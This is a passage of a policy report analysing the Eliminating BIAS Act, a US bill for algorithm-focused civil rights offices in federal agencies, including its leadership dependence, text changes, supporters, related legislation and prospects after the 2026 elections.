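| Joint statement (2024) | It was still on the Justice Department's website in September 2026. |

The CFPB's dates come from *Withdrawn Guidance*, a list on the bureau's website. HUD warned readers not to rely on any of the documents it had withdrawn. The laws behind the guidance remain in force, as National Law Review stresses in the EEOC's case. But employers now have less information about how the EEOC thinks Title VII applies to hiring software.

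The agencies don't seem to have formally withdrawn the joint statement on automated systems. But agencies have worked together to remove protections as well as create them. The Justice Department and the CFPB withdrew a joint statement on lending to noncitizens, according to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice and Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraw Joint Statement*. In August 2026, seven agencies jointly rescinded another on special credit programs, according to NCUA (2026), the federal regulator of credit unions.

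The statement on automated systems carries much less weight now because some signatories no longer accept disparate-impact claims. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* also criticizes the usual ways of measuring disparities. It calls the estimation of race from surnames and addresses "dodgy" and lists the four-fifths rule among other "suspect methodologies". The researchers who found the racial gap in tax audits used a method closely related to that kind of estimation. A working group that included the FTC might struggle to agree on how to test for racial disparities when an agency has no data on race.

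### Dependence on one appointee

The president appoints the head of the Civil Rights Division, and the last two have held nearly opposite views on algorithms. Kristen Clarke, who convened the four meetings, promised in the Justice Department's 2024 announcement to hold companies accountable for "unfair and discriminatory outcomes". In April 2026, the department moved to join a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and Clarke's successor, Harmeet Dhillon, said such laws require companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

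PBS News' *Harmeet Dhillon resigns after radical reshape of Justice Department's Civil Rights Division* (2026) reports that Dhillon resigned in November 2026 after dramatically changing the division's direction. Her departure is unlikely to change the division's policy. *Architect of Trump's attack on DEI to lead DOJ Civil Rights Division* (Cohen, 2026), published by Democracy Docket, a news site critical of the administration, reports the choice of her successor. Under the bill, an appointee who opposes DEI could leave the group idle or use it to discourage offices from looking for disparate impacts. The division has also lost about three-quarters of its attorneys, so even a leader who supported the group might have few people to run it.

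The division may also use AI in its own investigations. Dhillon said in The Harvard Crimson's *Former DOJ Civil Rights Chief Says Division Exploring AI Use* (2026) that it is exploring AI to analyze admissions data from universities it suspects of discrimination. She didn't name the tools. Such software could be a covered algorithm, and the official who convened the working group would then be responsible for a system that other members might want to question. Still, the division has its own reasons to want sound statistical methods, since it analyzes admissions by race.

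The sponsors had good reasons to choose this official. The division enforces civil rights law in education, employment, housing, lending and voting, so it knows more of the field than any single agency's office. In a 1980 order, President Carter gave the Attorney General the job of coordinating federal anti-discrimination law, and the Biden order built on that role. A new coordinator would need time to earn the same standing. Supporters of a strong presidency can also argue that voters choose a president partly to set enforcement priorities, and that an appointee answers to that president.

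President Trump has since used the coordinating role for the opposite policy. In an April 2025 order, he relied on the same 1980 order to direct the Attorney General to begin repealing disparate-impact rules at all agencies (Federal Register, 2025).

A statute would at least preserve the group when the presidency changes hands. It would also require independent regulators' offices to join, whereas the Biden order could only encourage them to attend. Congress could keep the Civil Rights Division in charge and make the group less dependent on its leader by requiring four meetings a year, letting any five members call another, and setting a date for a common report format. The statute should also require the group to be formed within 90 days of enactment, the same deadline the Biden order set for its first meeting, so that the format is ready before the first reports are due.

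## Getting the bill through Congress

The Eliminating BIAS Act will almost certainly lapse when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, as unpassed bills do. U.S. Congress records from September 2026 show no action on either version since the day it was introduced. The sponsors can reintroduce the bill in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers. It would still need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster and a probable veto.

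### How the text has changed

The U.S. Senate's *Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems Act of 2023* (2023) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems Act of 2024* (2024) have the same wording apart from the year in the title. Lee introduced the House bill on 1 November 2024, with two months left in that Congress. She began with ten cosponsors and ended with 14, all Democrats, according to the American Institute of Physics' web page *Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems Act of 2024* (2024). No version of the bill has left committee.

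The January 2026 versions attracted slightly more support. Six Democratic senators joined Markey, and eleven House Democrats initially joined Lee. By September, U.S. Congress records listed 16 House cosponsors. No Republican has cosponsored either version. The Senate bill went to the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, and the House bill went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, which had also received the 2024 version.

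The 2026 text contains the first substantive changes.

| Provision | 2023 and 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protected characteristics | No list | A list of 16 entries |
| Focus of the office's experts | Harms "resulting from covered algorithms" | Bias, discrimination and other harms, with no mention of algorithms |
| Harms that the report's mitigation steps and recommendations must address | Any bias, discrimination or other harm from covered algorithms | Harms from covered algorithms that are connected with a protected characteristic |

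The 2026 text's list of traits makes "bias" more precise. Under the earlier wording, an administration worried about "woke" chatbots could have filled its reports with complaints about political slant, which would be harder now. The list also narrows what the reports must cover. If an agency's software lost applications at random, the earlier texts would have required the office to report any steps the agency took to fix it, but the 2026 text would not, because the losses are unrelated to race, age or any other listed trait.

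The change to the experts' work looks like a drafting error. Read literally, the new sentence would let an agency comply by employing technologists who study discrimination in paper records and never examine an algorithm. The bill's title and reporting duties suggest that the experts are meant to examine algorithms, and restoring the four missing words would make that clear.

The rest of the bill is unchanged, including the coverage test, the reporting schedule, the working group and the open-ended funding clause. The sponsors reintroduced it ten months after the Department of Homeland Security laid off nearly all of its civil rights staff, but they added nothing to protect the new offices from similar layoffs.

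### Supporters and opponents

The announcement from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey lists endorsements of the 2026 bill from eleven organizations, including the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the National Urban League, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Trevor Project. Jina John of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law argued that the administration has encouraged agencies to adopt algorithms rapidly "without regard for civil rights," and that the bill offers an alternative in which agencies must report the harms. Marc Morial, the National Urban League's president, said the government should lead by example. Lee said that the bill "puts real guardrails in place," but this overstates what a bill without prohibitions or penalties can do. John's description of a reporting requirement is closer to the text.

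JustLeadershipUSA (2026), a group founded and led by formerly incarcerated people, endorsed the bill separately. It objects to the administration's push to make states hand over personal data about people who receive public assistance, and argues that feeding that data into unmonitored algorithms would create a "high-tech dragnet." A civil rights office could analyze whom such a system flagged and warn Congress, but it couldn't stop the data collection.

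Organized opposition to the bill is harder to identify. FedScoop's *Lawmakers call for civil rights offices at agencies* quoted no critics, and opponents have little reason to campaign against a bill that no committee has taken up. Some opponents object to its general approach. President Trump, who opposes disparate-impact enforcement, also prefers voluntary commitments over new AI regulation. In September 2026 he pledged that his administration "will not in any way hinder or stifle the Growth" of the industry (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills the same month.

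None of those statements or votes concerned the Eliminating BIAS Act. A Republican could oppose new rules for AI companies and still want agencies to check their own software. Opponents of this bill are more likely to object that it duplicates the work of Chief AI Officers and that looking for racial gaps would push agencies toward racial preferences.

### The AI Accountability Agenda and the AI Civil Rights Act

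In July 2026 Markey included the bill in his *AI Accountability Agenda*, which groups his proposals under six headings: workers, children's privacy and safety, civil rights, healthcare, data centers, and taxes on wealth. The civil rights section lists the Eliminating BIAS Act and the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025*. Markey and four other Democratic senators introduced the second bill on 2 December 2025. Representative Yvette Clarke of New York leads its House version, and Lee is one of three co-leaders.

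| Question | AI Civil Rights Act | Eliminating BIAS Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has new duties? | AI developers and organizations that deploy AI | Federal agencies |
| Must anyone test for bias? | Yes, before release or use, with an independent audit | No |
| Does it ban discriminatory algorithms? | Yes | No |
| What do individuals gain? | An appeal to a human, and legal protections if AI harms them | No new rights |
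| Which Senate committee has it? | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |

The row on individuals also draws on the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2025), which supports both bills.

In a 2021 case cited in the agenda, an algorithm that scored rental applicants gave a Massachusetts woman a low score, and she lost the apartment. She appealed with references showing she had paid rent on time for 16 consecutive years, but was told that nobody could override the decision. She sued, alleging discrimination by race and income, and eventually settled.

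The AI Civil Rights Act would have required the companies involved to get an audited assessment before using the algorithm, and it would have let the woman appeal to a person. The Eliminating BIAS Act would have required the housing department's civil rights office to have technologists who could study tenant scoring and report on it to Congress. That might have helped later applicants, but it would not have helped her.

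The Eliminating BIAS Act and the AI Civil Rights Act would work better together. A regulator's technologists need evidence about the software that companies use, and the audits under the AI Civil Rights Act could supply some of it if the regulator had access to them. Without the audits, an office might have to rely on whatever companies chose to share. The AI Civil Rights Act would do less than the Eliminating BIAS Act to change how agencies organize their own civil rights work.

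The AI Civil Rights Act has much broader backing than the Eliminating BIAS Act. *Jayapal, Markey, Clarke, Lee Reintroduce AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), from Representative Jayapal's office, lists more than 60 organizations that endorse the bill, including ten of the 11 in Markey's announcement of the Eliminating BIAS Act. It also lists the AFL-CIO, the Teamsters and several other unions, none of which appear in that announcement. Jody Calemine of the AFL-CIO explained the unions' interest by saying that companies use AI to hire, fire, surveil and discipline workers. The Eliminating BIAS Act, which reorganizes federal offices, offers those workers less. It would also place fewer demands on companies, so they might resist it less, but its supporters have less reason to push for it.

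### What the November elections changed

Both sponsors will return to Congress. Markey won another six-year term with 63 percent of the vote (Ruiz-Macias, *Healey, Markey Cruise to Reelection in Massachusetts Midterms*, 2026). On election night he promised an "epic fight" for his progressive agenda (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Markey reelected, vows 'epic fight' for his progressive agenda*, 2026). Lee won by more than 25 percentage points (Associated Press, *Democrats win the U.S. House and Senate*, 2026) and will serve in the majority for the first time.

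Markey and Lee will probably introduce the bill again, since each has done so in the last two Congresses and Markey included it in his July agenda. It may not be Lee's first priority, since Wolfson (2026), in *Q&A*, lists her hopes for the new Congress as funding for medical research, affordable housing, the environment and infrastructure in her district.

The bill's two committees will also have new leaders. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, has chaired the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in this Congress. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, described herself as its incoming chair on 18 November and promised that one of its first hearings would be on AI safety, according to a copy of her post on Votewiser's *Margaret Wood Hassan NH Democratic Senator*. She was responding to an investigation in which AI systems produced plans for terrorist attacks, so the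 hearing may not cover discrimination. Robert Garcia, a California Democrat, is likely to chair the House committee. In *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026), the law firm K&L Gates expects him to concentrate on corruption, the cost of living and corporate practices such as the misuse of personal data. Neither Hassan nor Garcia had cosponsored the bill by September.

If the committees approve a new bill, it should pass more easily in the House than in the Senate. K&L Gates put the Democratic majority in the House at 250 seats or more, and a bill needs only 218 votes if every member votes. The firm counted at least 54 Democratic seats in the Senate, where opponents can filibuster most bills. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, so 54 Democrats would need six Republicans to join them.

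Democrats could weaken the filibuster, but that now looks less likely. According to *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team* (Stanton, 2026), Schumer kept his post as their Senate leader by defeating Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to change how the filibuster works. Two of the bill's cosponsors, Elizabeth Warren and Cory Booker, will hold posts on Schumer's team. They could press for a vote, but they can't provide the Republican votes the bill needs.

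President Trump would then have to sign the bill, or leave it unsigned for ten days (not counting Sundays) while Congress was in session. He seems more likely to veto it, because it would make agencies employ people to look for the kind of disparities he has told them to stop pursuing. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. With the votes of 250 Democrats in the House and 54 in the Senate, the sponsors would still need 40 House Republicans and 13 Senate Republicans. They have none so far, and unless that changes, the full bill has little chance of becoming law before a new president takes office in January 2029.

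### Other routes

Parts of the bill could pass sooner inside legislation that the president wants or needs. Spending bills are the most promising option because Congress has to fund agencies every year, and vetoing a spending bill can force agencies to close. Democrats could use one to reserve money for technologists in existing civil rights offices and forbid agencies to spend it on anything else. At $300,000 a post, six technologists at each of the 13 large agencies would cost about $23 million a year, which is small for a federal budget.

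Spending bills still need the president's signature and, in practice, 60 votes in the Senate. Bargaining over them can also shrink an office. The January 2026 compromise, for example, cut the Homeland Security civil rights office's budget to $10 million. Congressional rules discourage members from writing permanent law into spending bills.

The annual defense authorization act could make permanent changes. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and members often attach unrelated measures to it. The act passed in 2022 included the law that puts agencies' reports to Congress online, as well as the Advancing American AI Act, which wrote the AI use case inventories into statute. Congress even overrode Trump's veto of a defense act on 1 January 2021. But negotiators from both parties settle the final text, and they tend to drop provisions that could keep the act from passing.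 A civil rights measure with no Republican sponsor would be easy to drop. A narrower version, covering only the Defense Department's hiring and promotion software, might have a better chance.

Congress could also require the offices in a larger AI bill, but the sponsors might dislike its other provisions. The agenda condemns Republican attempts to stop states from regulating AI, including a proposed ten-year moratorium. If a compromise required the offices but overrode state laws, Illinois and New Jersey might lose their rules on discriminatory hiring software. I think the sponsors should refuse such a compromise, because people harmed by that software would give up enforceable protections in exchange for reports to Congress.

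Committees can do some of the work without a new law. Federal News Network's *DHS to face aggressive investigations, oversight in next Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats plan to investigate subjects including ICE's rapid expansion. According to *Democrats Flip the Senate*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, Hassan could issue subpoenas on her own authority under current rules after notifying the committee's senior Republican, a power that most Senate chairs lack. Garcia would have similar power in the House if his committee keeps its rules.

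Either chair could demand the test results for Mobile Fortify, broken down by race and sex. They could also ask every agency whether it has a civil rights office and how many technologists work there. The answers would give the sponsors figures they now lack, and Republicans might find it harder to dismiss a list of agencies that have no one qualified to check their software.
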